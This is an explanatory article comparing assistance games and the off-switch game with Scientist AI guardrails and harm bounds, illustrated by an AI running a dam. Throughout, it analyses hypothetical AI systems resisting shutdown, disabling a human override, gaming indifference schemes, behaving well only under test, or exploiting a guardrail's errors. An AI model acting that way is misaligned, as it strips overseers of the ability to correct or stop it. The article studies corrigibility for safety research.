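# Deference to humans and conservative refusal: two ways to get safety from an AI's uncertainty

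## Two designs that treat uncertainty as a safety feature

AI safety is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. An AI that acts on its own needs an objective, and one of the field's oldest problems is that the people who build the AI can get that objective wrong. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which a robot vacuum cleaner, rewarded each time it cleans up dirt, does best by dumping the dirt back on the floor and cleaning it up again. The owner can unplug a vacuum cleaner, but more capable systems may have reason to keep people from correcting or stopping them, since they can't achieve their objectives while they are off.

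Two proposed designs try to use an AI's own uncertainty to make it safer. In an *assistance game*, the AI tries to maximise a person's utility without knowing what that utility is, and it learns about it from what the person does. This uncertainty gives the AI a reason for *deference*, which means leaving the decision to a person and accepting correction. *Scientist AI* is a system without goals that estimates probabilities from many competing theories of the world. A check can then block any action that looks too likely to do harm, so uncertainty can lead to a *refusal*.

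### Utility, belief and the value of information

Both designs use terms from decision theory, the mathematical study of choice. A *utility* is a number that measures how good an outcome is for somebody. Researchers who train AI by trial and error call the same kind of number a *reward*. The *expected value* of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A rational agent, in the textbook sense, picks the action with the highest expected value.

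The probabilities express beliefs, which change with evidence. An AI's *prior* is the set of weights it gives to competing hypotheses before it sees the data, and its *posterior* is the set it gives them afterwards. Bayes' rule gives the posterior by multiplying each hypothesis's prior weight by the probability of the data under that hypothesis, then rescaling the weights so that they add up to one.

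Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate these ideas with a robot that makes paperclips and staples for a person. A number θ between 0 and 1 measures how much she cares about paperclips relative to staples, and a batch of p paperclips and q staples is worth θp + (1 − θ)q to her. She knows θ, but the robot does not. The robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. If its prior treats every value of θ as equally likely, the average is ½. Then 90 of either item has an expected value of 45 and the mixed batch has a value of 50, so it makes the mixed batch.

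Another robot, certain that θ is exactly ½, calculates the same three numbers and makes the same batch. An expected value is a weighted sum, so averaging an action's scores under each possible reward gives the same result as scoring the action once under the average reward. This holds for long plans as well as single moves, as long as the weights stay fixed. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes it as well known that, in Markov decision processes, the standard model of step-by-step decisions, replacing a spread of reward functions with its average leaves behaviour unchanged. An AI that is merely unsure about its reward therefore behaves just like one that is certain of the average, and has any reasons that AI would have to get round an off switch.

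The result depends on the agent being unable to learn more about its reward. Suppose the person first makes two items herself while the robot watches. If she simply does what is best for her, she makes two paperclips when θ is above ½ and two staples when it is below. If the robot sees two paperclips, it can rule out the lower half of the range. The average of the remaining values is ¾, which changes the result of the robot's calculation.

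| The robot makes | Worth to the person | Expected value before watching | Expected value after she makes two paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 paperclips | 90θ | 45 | 67.5 |
| 50 of each | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 90 staples | 90(1 − θ) | 45 | 22.5 |

If she makes two staples, the robot makes 90 staples by the same arithmetic. It can expect 67.5 if it watches before choosing and 50 if it does not. The gap of 17.5 is the *value of information*, the expected gain from learning something before a choice. When learning is free, this value is never negative for an ideal decision maker, because it can always ignore what it has learned. The robot that is certain of ½ gains nothing from watching, because it keeps its belief after seeing the two paperclips and makes 50 of each. Uncertainty about the reward affects behaviour through what the agent can still learn, and in an assistance game the agent learns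 from a person.

### Unsure about people, or unsure about the world

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, at the University of California, Berkeley, developed the assistance game under the name *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL). Inverse reinforcement learning, an older technique, infers a person's reward from her behaviour. A robot that adopted this reward as its own would seek coffee for itself after watching people get coffee in the morning. In CIRL, the robot's fixed aim is instead to get the person what she wants. The two act step by step in a shared world, observe each other's actions, and receive the same reward. That reward depends on a parameter θ that only the person observes, although both know the prior over it. Because they share the reward, the person gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, without anyone having to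 write either activity into an objective. The shared reward also gives the robot a reason to defer. In the off-switch paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that letting a rational person decide whether such a robot goes ahead never lowers its expected reward.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, note that computing the best strategy for an assistance game is intractable in general, because the robot has to plan over all the beliefs it might come to hold. They find exact solutions for games in which the person can reveal her goal in a single move.

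In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his collaborators proposed Scientist AI as an alternative to the autonomous agents that leading AI companies are building. Its uncertainty is about *theories*, each a complete hypothesis about how the world produces observations, including how likely an action is to cause harm. The prior favours theories with short descriptions. Each extra bit of length halves a theory's weight, so ten extra bits cut it by a factor of 1,024. Data then moves weight towards the theories that predicted it well, and the system answers a question by averaging the predictions of all the theories according to their posterior weights. Bengio and colleagues want this mainly to prevent overconfidence. When two explanations fit the data equally well and only one implies that an action is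 harmful, ordinary training may settle on either, while the average includes both. A *guardrail*, which checks each proposed action or answer, can block it if the estimated probability of harm passes a limit.

Averaging loses information here too, as it did in the office-supplies example. Suppose two theories have equal weight, and harm is impossible under one and certain under the other. Their average is one half, the same probability that a single theory would give if the danger really were a coin toss. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, had already described a stricter rule that uses the disagreement. They imagine a committee of wise people, one of whom holds the correct theory, but nobody knows which one. Anyone who follows the most pessimistic member cannot underestimate the danger. Applying this idea to the theories that are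 still plausible given the data yields a *harm bound*, a number that the true probability of harm does not exceed under stated conditions.

The robot in an assistance game is an agent that acts in pursuit of an aim, whereas Scientist AI is a predictor that takes a question and returns a probability. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, in *The Scientist AI*, compare it to the laws of physics, which make an apple fall the same way whether the person asleep under the tree is good or bad. They divide agency into affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence, and they hope to build a system that is highly intelligent but has narrow affordances and hardly any goal-directedness. To that end, their training method excludes all feedback about the effects of the system's answers on the world.

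A predictor takes no actions itself, but it can be part of a guardrail for an agent. The agent proposes an action, the predictor estimates the harm, and the guardrail allows or blocks the action. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that compares the odds of harm if the system answers with the odds of harm under *abstention*, which means giving no answer or taking no action. If answering raises the odds too much, the system returns no prediction, which can trigger a safe fallback. The paper's safety argument covers only the predictor, not any agent that engineers might build around it. Parts of the design also exist only as requirements. For example, the training data must distinguish facts about the world from records of what people claimed, and the paper specifies what converting the data must achieve but gives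 no finished algorithm for doing it. Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to pursue the work, and LawZero (2026) announced in September that Canada and Germany had committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars to it.

Wishes and facts can't be completely separated, because somebody has to interpret the word "harm". Bengio and colleagues include the possible readings of a safety rule in the same distribution of hypotheses as everything else. They also let the guardrail pass a doubtful case to a human, so a working system could use both deference and refusal. The two protections still depend on different things, and an example that separates them makes the difference easier to see.

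### An early release from a dam

Suppose an AI runs a dam above a farming valley and a small town. The reservoir is nearly full, forecasters expect heavy rain within three days, and the AI proposes to release water now. An early release would make room for the rain, but it would also use up water the farmers were counting on for the summer and flood the low fields beside the river.

In one version of the case, the AI can accurately predict how many hectares will flood, how much stored water will be lost, and how far the danger from the storm will fall. It does not know whether people would give up part of a harvest for a somewhat safer week. The duty engineer, who represents the people of the valley, can judge this when she sees the plan. The AI can open the gates, switch itself off, or send her the proposal and wait for her decision. These moves make up the *off-switch game*, the smallest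 assistance game about shutdown.

In the other version, the AI is uncertain about the river rather than about values. Everybody agrees that the harm to avoid is a flood in the town. On one account, the channel below the dam can carry the release within its banks. On another, silt has raised the riverbed since the last survey, and the same release would go over the levee and into the town. The records fit both accounts because nobody has released that much water since the survey. A predictor weighs the accounts, and a guardrail allows or blocks the proposed release. If the guardrail blocks it, the gates stay shut, which may not be safe with a storm on the way.

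Both versions assume that the engineer has a utility function for the AI to discover when it consults her. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects to this, drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. If some values share no common measure, then the "true utility function" that an assistance game tries to estimate does not exist, and being unsure which function a person has does not allow for the possibility that she has none. The objection has some force at the dam, where a lost harvest and a danger to people's homes do not obviously convert into each other. The engineer's yes or no may still be well worth having, but the objection weakens the proof that asking her cannot hurt, because the proof assumes that her answer reflects a numerical utility.

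The river version assumes that the correct theory is on the list. The bounds that Bengio and colleagues derived in 2024 require the true theory to have some weight in the prior. If no theory in the predictor includes the silt, the guardrail will compute a low risk and allow the release.

### What makes one protection sturdier than another

A protection is sturdier when more things have to go wrong before it fails, and when people would notice that it had failed. The number matters because any single failure may be fairly likely. If one mistaken belief about the farmers is enough for the AI to open the gates without asking, the engineer's veto gave little protection even while it was working. The protection would be stronger if a flood required an outdated survey, a predictor that had discarded the silt account too early and a limit that somebody had set too high, all on the same day.

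Neither design's failures are obviously easier to notice. If the AI stops sending proposals, the engineer may ask why, or she may assume it is a quiet week. If she approves everything without reading it, the record looks the same as that of a careful engineer who agrees with the proposals. A guardrail that blocks too much will bring complaints from the farmers within days. One that no longer detects a real danger keeps passing releases, and its log looks the same as it would if there were good grounds for passing them. At a dam, noticing a failure helps the town only if someone does so before the gates open, because nobody can take the water back.

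## Why an agent unsure of human wishes lets people stop it

The engineer's veto protects the valley only if the AI sends her the proposal. An AI with a fixed objective that counts the release as a success has a reason not to send it, because she might refuse. The off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues models an AI that works for the person at the switch and is unsure what she wants. Under conditions the game specifies, such an AI does better by asking her.

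### The three moves and what they pay

The AI moves first. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets the action go ahead or switches the AI off. Acting without asking includes anything that keeps her from making that choice. At the dam, the AI could disable the engineer's override or open the gates at night before she has read the plan.

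Let U be the value of the action to the person. She knows U, while the AI has only a probability distribution over it. Both receive the same payoff, U if the action happens, by either route, and 0 if it does not. U measures how much better or worse the release would be than keeping the gates closed, so a payoff of 0 does not mean that closed gates are safe with a storm coming.

Suppose the AI thinks there is a 90% chance that people in the valley would gladly trade some of the harvest for a safer week, in which case the release is worth +10. It thinks there is a 10% chance that they would regard the lost harvest as a disaster, in which case the release is worth −40. When the engineer sees the plan, she will know which is true and choose accordingly.

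| The AI's move | Release worth +10 (probability 0.9) | Release worth −40 (probability 0.1) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | +10 | −40 | 5 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the engineer | +10 (she approves) | 0 (she refuses) | 9 |

An AI that had no way to ask would open the gates, because 5 is more than 0. One that can ask expects 9, so it gains 4 by waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this gain Δ, the AI's incentive to let the person switch it off:

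Δ = E[π(U)U] − max{E[U], 0}

E means expected value, and π(U) is the chance that the person lets the action proceed when it is worth U. The first term is the value of waiting for her decision. The second is the value of the better alternative, either acting alone or shutting down. When Δ is positive, the AI waits. When Δ is negative, the AI acts alone if E[U] is positive and shuts itself down if E[U] is negative.

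### Why waiting is never worse

Theorem 1 of the off-switch paper assumes a rational person, one who approves the action if U is zero or more and refuses if U is negative. π(U) is then either 1 or 0, and waiting yields the larger of U and 0. The expected value of waiting is therefore E[max{U, 0}].

The rest of the proof compares waiting with acting and with switching off. For every value of U, max{U, 0} is at least U, so its average is at least E[U], the value of acting. It is also never below 0, so its average is at least 0, the value of switching off. Waiting is at least as good as either alternative, so Δ ≥ 0.

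If the action might be bad, waiting is strictly better than acting, because the person will prevent the loss. If it might be good, waiting is strictly better than switching off, because she will let the gain through. When both are possible, Δ is strictly positive and equals the smaller of the two advantages:

Δ = min{E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0), E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0)}

In the dam example, these are 40 × 0.1 = 4 and 10 × 0.9 = 9, so Δ, the harm that the AI expects the engineer to prevent, is again 4.

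The theorem holds even for an AI that is nearly sure the person will approve, but the incentive can become very small. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) works through an example of Russell's in which an assistant, Rob, considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice. If the hotel's worth to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, booking it outright has an expected value of 10 and asking first has 18. If the range is −10 to 90, Rob is 90% sure that she wants the hotel, and the expected values are 40 for booking and 40.5 for asking.

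The AI at the dam is also 90% sure of approval, but it gains 4 by asking while Rob gains half a point, because its possible mistake is larger. Alice's worst case is a hotel she mildly dislikes. More confidence would shrink the gain. An AI that was 99% sure the release was worth +10 would gain only 0.4 from asking, so learning can weaken the incentive to ask. The gain peaks at 8 when the AI is 80% sure. Acting and switching off are then both worth 0, so the AI has no basis for choosing between them without asking.

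Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove the result again in a setting closer to machine learning. A person first reveals preferences about some underlying decision, and a learning model uses them to estimate her utility before the AI chooses its move. If she is rational, the AI still stays under her supervision. If her rationality is limited, they prove that the AI stays under her supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about her utility, which a model that outputs a single best guess does not do.

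Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare Theorem 1 to the result that free information never has negative expected value. Neth objects that this result, as I. J. Good proved it in 1967, relies on strong assumptions about the agent. The agent must maximise expected utility and be certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule, although exact updating is computationally intractable. Agents that give special weight to the worst case sometimes prefer not to learn, because the evidence might mislead them.

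The result of the basic game still holds despite this objection. If the person is rational, waiting turns out at least as well as either alternative in every possible case, so a cautious decision rule favours it too. The person's decision also takes effect directly, without the AI having to update its beliefs. Neth's objection is stronger when the engineer's answer is only advice and the AI chooses again after hearing it, or when the AI might mishear a yes as a no.

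Other conditions are harder to do without. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, point out that in the original game the two players get exactly the same payoff, asking doesn't reduce it, and the person knows everything the AI knows. Each of these conditions can fail at a dam. For instance, if the delay while the engineer reads the plan reduces the payoff by more than 4, the AI does better to open the gates without waiting.

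### Why a lightning strike earns no deference

The proof relies only on the fact that the person refuses when the action is bad. Suppose instead that lightning might cut the AI's power while it waits, so that the action goes ahead with a fixed probability p regardless of its value U. Waiting is then worth p × E[U], which is never more than the larger of E[U], the value of acting at once, and 0, the value of not acting. The AI therefore gains nothing by waiting, and it usually loses.

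Suppose lightning leaves the AI running nine times in ten, as often as the engineer would approve the release. Waiting through the storm is then worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, while waiting for the engineer is worth 9. The difference arises because the engineer stops only harmful releases, while lightning is as likely to stop a good release as a bad one. Acting at once is worth 5, so the AI has a small reason (0.5) to shield itself from lightning and a large reason (4) to leave the engineer's switch alone.

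When E[U] is positive, as it is here, the incentive splits into two parts:

Δ = Cov(π(U), U) − P(refusal) × E[U]

The first term is a covariance, which measures how strongly approval goes with the action being worth more. The second is what the AI would expect to lose if refusals were unrelated to U. For the engineer this gives 4.5 − 0.5 = 4. For the lightning the covariance is zero, which leaves −0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a formula of this form for an AI whose beliefs follow a bell curve. The AI's reason to defer comes entirely from the covariance term, so it has no more reason to defer to a person whose decisions it believes are unrelated to what is good than to the lightning.

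A refusal also removes the AI's reason to go ahead. Before the engineer answers, the AI expects the release to be worth 5. If a rational engineer refuses, the AI learns that the release is worth −40.

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves that, under a few conditions that look harmless, an agent will often interfere with its shutdown button, either to stop people pressing it or to get it pressed, even to its own detriment. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that this describes what an agent prefers when nobody has asked it to stop. His dog would rather eat something disgusting found on a walk than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, a request to shut down is evidence that carrying on could be very harmful, and an AI that treats it that way may come to prefer being off.

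Thorstad recognises that his reply would not cover an AI that is badly confused about human preferences or largely indifferent to them. The reply also assumes that somebody has already made a request, whereas an AI might prevent the engineer from making one. The off-switch game addresses that possibility because Δ is the value of her being able to answer. If the line to her office failed, the AI at the dam would give up as much as 4 to repair it before deciding about the release.

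### An AI that is certain

Now suppose the AI's average estimate is the same as before, but it is certain that the release is worth exactly 5. Acting is worth 5, and waiting is worth 5 times the chance that the engineer approves. If she is perfectly rational, she will approve, and the two options are worth the same. If there is a 2% chance that she refuses by mistake, waiting is worth 4.9, so the AI opens the gates without waiting for her approval.

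By Corollary 1 of the off-switch paper, when an AI puts all its belief on a single value of U, waiting is optimal if and only if the person is rational. The uncertain AI, unlike the certain one, can tolerate some human error, because errors would have to reduce the value of waiting by more than 4 before acting alone became better.

The AI also cannot learn from her refusal. A possibility with a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence, so the AI has to attribute any refusal to error, even if the release is really worth −40. The switch would still be necessary if the AI's belief about her utility were accurate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that an AI could know a person's utility function perfectly and still choose a course she knows to be disastrous, because it lacks a fact she has.

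Uncertainty helps only if the AI thinks its action might do harm. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues described this problem in *Corrigibility* (2015), before the off-switch game existed. They imagine programmers who tell an AI to maximise people's internal satisfaction and leave it unsure what satisfies them. The AI would investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it would resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop the drugging. Every possibility it considers makes drugging people worthwhile, so P(U < 0) is zero and, by Theorem 1, so is Δ. Likewise, an AI at the dam that was unsure only whether the release was worth +2 or +8 would treat the engineer just as the certain AI does.

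### Making the AI indifferent to shutdown

Uncertainty is one of several proposed ways to get an AI to accept shutdown. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) list three others in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*. Designers could keep the AI from learning that shutdown is possible, make it indifferent to whether people stop it, or make it prefer to be off, so that it shuts itself down once it can do damage.

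Indifference goes back to *Utility indifference* by Armstrong (2010), who imagines an AI wired to explosives, with a person holding the detonator in case the AI turns against people. An ordinary AI that planned to defect would first try to seize the detonator. An AI that valued being blown up exactly as much as defecting successfully would leave the detonator alone, because the extra step would only make its plan more likely to fail.

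Soares and colleagues studied the idea as a route to *corrigible* AI, which cooperates when its creators try to correct it or shut it down. They wanted an AI that shuts down when someone presses a button, has no incentive to prevent or cause this, builds new systems only if they obey the button too, and otherwise pursues its normal goal. A fixed reward for shutting down does not achieve this, because the AI will try to stop people from pressing the button if the reward is too low and try to get them to press it, perhaps by doing harm on purpose, if the reward is too high.

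Their version of indifference adjusts the reward to fit the situation. Let N be the AI's normal utility and S a utility that favours shutting down properly. If nobody presses the button, the AI receives N. If somebody does, it receives S plus a correction f, which depends on what the AI did beforehand:

f = E[N | no press] − E[S | press]

The correction makes the AI's expected utility the same whether or not it is stopped. At the dam, an AI that expected 5 from an uninterrupted release would also expect 5 if the engineer stopped it. Soares and colleagues prove that such an AI will shut down when it observes the press, and that it will not give up any utility to change the probability of a press. This does not require the AI to be unsure what people want, or people to choose well, so the AI would shut down just as readily if lightning triggered the button.

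The same equality gives the AI no reason to keep the switch working. Soares and colleagues describe an AI that writes the software for heavy machinery on a building site. The AI will not make the small extra effort needed to have the machines obey the shutdown button, however dangerous the machines would be after a shutdown. By contrast, the AI in the off-switch game would give up as much as 4 to keep the engineer's answer available.

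Indifference can also reward the AI for pressing its own button. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5 on average. It could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected utility without a press is 10. The correction gives the AI the same 10 when the button is pressed, so building the arm is worth 10 however the coin lands. The AI behaves as if arranging to be off after bad luck could prevent the bad luck. Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might remove this fault, and they considered the problem of neglected machinery harder to fix.

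### Ranking obedience above other goals

A designer can also make deference a goal in its own right. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an AI five goals in order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. In the one-step game, the AI scores +1 on deference if it waits for a person and −1 if it acts alone or switches itself off. It maximises a weighted sum of its five scores, with weights far enough apart that lower-priority goals cannot outweigh higher ones.

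In the dam example, suppose the task has a weight of 1 and its payoffs always lie between −40 and +40. Waiting instead of acting can then lower the task payoff by at most 80, and it gains twice the weight on deference. If these were the only two goals, any deference weight above 40 would make the agent wait. The goals between deference and the task raise the required weight.

Nayebi proves that every optimal policy in this game waits for the person whenever it can. The proof doesn't depend on uncertainty about preferences or on the person's rationality. Even if the AI were certain that the release was worth +10 and that the engineer would wrongly refuse it, it would still send her the proposal. Nayebi also extends the design to longer tasks, where any system the AI creates inherits the same five goals. This addresses the requirement that indifference failed to meet on the building site. If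 the AI has to learn the goals from data, the bound on its chance of breaking a safety rule in the one-step game grows in proportion to the error in what it learns.

Fixed weights work here because the task payoff has a limit. If the stakes at the dam could reach 10,000, a weight of 50 on deference would no longer be enough. Benavoli and colleagues propose a strict ranking that needs no such limit, in which shutdown instructions come first and no amount of success at the task can make up for evading one. They also show why the ranking has to refer to the instruction itself. An AI whose preference for being on or off doesn't change with the person's request cannot be both useful and reliably stoppable.

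Soares and colleagues had already objected to penalising an AI for deception or for blocking the switch when its main goal still favours such behaviour. The AI then has a reason to search for behaviour that the penalty's wording doesn't cover, and they argue that a design that runs this search is already at fault, even if the search will probably fail. They point out that nobody would fix a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to compete with the heating coil. Nayebi's ranking is more systematic than a list of penalties, since the higher goals take priority in every conflict that the scores detect. But the task goal can still work against them wherever a score measures deference poorly. In an assistance game, the AI's goal of serving the engineer's wishes is itself the reason to ask her, as long as it thinks she may know something about those wishes that it does not.

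Nayebi proves that an AI can meet the one-step conditions for corrigibility and still do more harm than good on average, and that a beneficial AI can fail to be corrigible. To guarantee a benefit, he also assumes that the person stops the AI whenever stopping is the better choice and that being off is not harmful on average. Human judgement therefore matters in both designs, though at different points. Suppose that the release is as likely to be worth −40 as +10, and that the engineer approves every proposal without reading it. Acting and asking are then both worth −15 on average. An AI in an assistance game that knows her habits will switch itself off, while Nayebi's AI will ask her, receive her approval and open the gates.

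## How rival theories of the world lead to a refusal

The engineer's veto protects the valley only if she can judge what a release would do. In the river version of the dam case, she may know no more about the silt than the AI does. A guardrail can still make the AI refuse the release when a credible theory predicts a flood, even if the evidence favours a theory that predicts no flood.

The guardrail checks each action when the agent proposes it, whereas developers mostly test an AI before they release it. Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* describes such tests as spot checks. They can reveal a problem, but passing them proves little, because conditions in use may differ from those in the test and an AI that recognises a test may behave well only during it.

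### The most pessimistic credible theory

Suppose the committee that Bengio and colleagues imagine has ten members, whose theories fit the data equally well. Nine of them put the chance of harm at 1%, and the tenth puts it at 60%. The average of their estimates, weighted equally, is 6.9%. If the tenth member is right, the true danger is almost nine times that. The highest estimate, 60%, can't be too low as long as one of the ten is right.

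An AI's theories are not equally credible, and a long enough list will include a far-fetched one that predicts disaster from almost any action. Following the most pessimistic theory would block nearly everything, so a guardrail needs a cut-off that removes far-fetched theories but is unlikely to remove the true one. Bengio and colleagues (2024) work out where that cut-off can be.

The paper treats harm as a yes-or-no event, such as water reaching the town. Each theory has a weight, its posterior probability, and assigns a probability of harm to each action. The aim is to bound the probability of harm under the true theory without knowing which theory is true. All the results assume that the true theory is among those considered and has a prior above zero.

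### A bound for independent data

In the simplest case, the observations are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, like repeated throws of the same die. A theorem that Joseph Doob published in 1949 shows that the weight of the true theory then tends to 1 as data accumulate. From some number of observations, N, onward, the true theory outweighs every rival.

From then on, the guardrail can find a safe estimate with a simple search. It multiplies each theory's weight by its harm probability, selects the theory with the largest product, and uses that theory's harm probability as the harm bound. Suppose that at the dam, the clear-channel theory has weight 0.9 and gives the release a 0.01 chance of flooding the town, while the silt theory has weight 0.1 and gives it a 0.60 chance. The products are 0.009 and 0.06, so the search selects the silt theory and the bound is 0.60.

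The proof takes one line. Let w* and h* belong to the true theory, and w′ and h′ to the selected one:

w* × h′ ≥ w′ × h′ ≥ w* × h*

The left-hand inequality holds because the true theory has the largest weight, and the right-hand one holds because the selected theory has the largest product. Dividing by w* gives h′ ≥ h*, so the bound is at least the true probability of harm.

The proof shows that N exists, but the operator of a dam can't use it to determine whether she has reached N. How quickly she reaches it depends on how differently the theories predict the data. Ordinary flows fit the clear-channel and silt theories equally well, so such readings leave the weights at 0.9 and 0.1 however many the AI collects. If there really is silt, the true theory may therefore never have the largest weight. The theorem excludes this situation by requiring that any two theories can be distinguished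 using the data. In this example, the search still selects the silt theory because its estimate of 0.60 is so high, but if its weight were below about 1.6%, the search would select the clear-channel theory and the bound would fall to 0.01.

Independence is also unrealistic at a dam. Each release changes the river, silt builds up over the years, and the AI's decisions determine which flows it observes.

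### How far the true theory can fall

Without independence, misleading evidence can push down the weight of the true theory and keep it down. Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, this weight never drops below δ times the theory's prior, where δ is a probability of failure that the designers are willing to accept. If the silt theory is true and its prior was 0.1, the chance that its weight ever falls below 0.01 is at most 10%, and the chance that it ever falls below 0.001 is at most 1%.

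The proof tracks W, which is 1 divided by the weight of the true theory. W rises when evidence is misleading and falls when it is helpful, but on average it does not rise. For example, suppose the AI can measure the channel's depth at one point, and the reading will be shallow with probability 0.8 if there is silt and 0.4 if there is none. The silt theory is true and has weight 0.1, so W starts at 10.

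| Reading | Probability, given silt | New weight of the silt theory | New W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 0.8 | 0.182 | 5.5 |
| Deep | 0.2 | 0.036 | 28 |

The average of the new values is 0.8 × 5.5 + 0.2 × 28 = 10, which is W's starting value. A misleading reading raises W by more than a helpful one lowers it, but it is rarer. The same cancellation happens with any number of theories and any kind of observation. If some observations are impossible under the true theory, W may fall on average.

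The last step uses an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939. If a quantity is never negative and doesn't rise on average, the chance that it ever reaches k times its starting value is at most 1/k. Setting k to 1/δ gives the result. Bengio and colleagues compare W to a share price. If the price had more than a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value, an investor could buy at the start, sell at that level and expect a profit, which is impossible if the price doesn't rise on average.

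No general argument can improve much on this limit. Suppose the silt theory gives a deep reading a 10% chance, the clear-channel theory treats a deep reading as certain, and no later observation can tell the two apart. If there is silt, the reading will still come out deep one time in ten, and the weight of the silt theory will then drop from 0.1 to about 0.011 and stay there. This is close to the limit of 0.01 for δ = 0.1.

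### The cautious set

This limit gives a weak bound on harm. With probability 1 − δ, the true theory's weight is at least δ times its prior. The true probability of harm is then at most the largest product of any theory's weight and the probability of harm under that theory, divided by δ times the true theory's prior. At the dam, with δ = 0.1 and a prior of 0.1 for silt, this is 0.06 ÷ 0.01 = 6. A bound of 6 on a probability is useless, and Bengio and colleagues note that this version of the bound can go far above 1.

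They get a better bound by using the limit to decide which theories to keep. They sort the theories from heaviest to lightest and keep each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the heavier ones. The theories they keep form the *cautious set*, and the harm bound is the highest harm probability that any of them assigns. The heaviest theory is always in the set. With α = 1 it is the only one, and lowering α lets in more.

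By the main theorem, if α is less than δ times the prior of the true theory, then the true theory is in the cautious set at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. This holds because the weight of the true theory stays above α with probability at least 1 − δ, and any theory with a weight of at least α passes the test, since the combined weight of any group of theories is at most 1. Whenever the true theory is in the set, the true probability of harm cannot exceed the highest probability of harm under any theory in the set.

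The guarantee covers every moment and every proposed action together, because if the true theory is in the set, all the bounds hold at once. An agent that proposes a thousand different releases therefore gets no extra chance of finding one whose danger the bound understates. The guarantee assumes exact calculations, but a working guardrail would approximate them with a neural network. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to ensure that the agent has not learned to exploit the network's errors.

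*CIVeX* (2026) applies similar reasoning to language agents that do jobs such as restarting a service or migrating a database. Its checker uses several causal graphs, which are diagrams of what affects what, and calculates a low estimate of the action's effect under each one. The agent may act only if none of these estimates is negative. If each estimate has a 5% error rate and the true graph is among those checked, the chance that the agent carries out a harmful action is at most 5%. This bound holds however many graphs there are, because the action must pass under the true one. If a single favourable graph were enough, the checker would have to divide the error rate by the number of graphs to keep the same bound.

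### The decision at the dam

Suppose the guardrail refuses any action whose estimated chance of flooding the town is above 0.1. Whether it refuses the proposed release depends on how it combines the theories.

| Rule | Calculation | Estimate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over theories | 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.60 | 0.069 | Allow |
| Largest product of weight and harm | Silt theory selected | 0.60 | Refuse |
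| Cautious set, α = 0.05 | Both theories in the set | 0.60 | Refuse |
| Cautious set, α = 0.2 | Clear-channel theory only | 0.01 | Allow |

The silt theory has 0.1 of the combined weight, so it passes the test when α is 0.05 and fails when α is 0.2. Changing α moves the estimate from 0.60 to 0.01, although the AI's beliefs about the river stay the same.

The theorem supports the refusal less than one might expect. Past records have not separated the theories, so the prior of the silt theory is also 0.1. If that theory is true, α = 0.05 satisfies the theorem's condition only when δ is above 0.5, so the theorem guarantees the bound with a probability of just under 50%. For a 95% guarantee, the designers would need α below 0.005. With α = 0.2, no value of δ satisfies the condition, so the theorem gives no guarantee if the silt theory is true. Since the designers don't know which theory is true,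 they have to choose α based on the least likely theory they want to guard against.

The cautious set also depends on how finely we divide the theories. Suppose we split the silt theory into ten, each placing the silt in a different stretch of the river and each with weight 0.01. Their combined weight is still 0.1 and the average is still 0.069. But with α = 0.05 none of the ten passes the test, so the bound falls to 0.01 and the guardrail allows the release. To keep all ten, α could be no higher than 0.01. This matters because a theory that explains everything the AI has observed would be very detailed and would share its weight with many near-copies. Bengio and colleagues would like to find bounds that need only partial explanations, like the stories people tell about what might go wrong before a risky decision.

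### Averaging or taking the worst

The 2025 Scientist AI paper by Bengio and colleagues uses the average across theories for ordinary questions. Fornasiere and colleagues add that the system has no drive to run an experiment to settle which of two equally good theories is true. For guardrails, the 2025 paper also proposes estimating bounds on worst-case scenarios and blocking an action if harm is plausible under any reasonable interpretation of the safety rules.

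If you trust the weights, the average is the correct forecast. If 10% of dams with records like these had silt below them, early releases would flood about 6.9% of the towns. The worst plausible estimate would be sixty times too high at the other 90% of dams, but it is meant to protect the towns where the less likely theory is true. The average of 0.069 is far too low for those towns.

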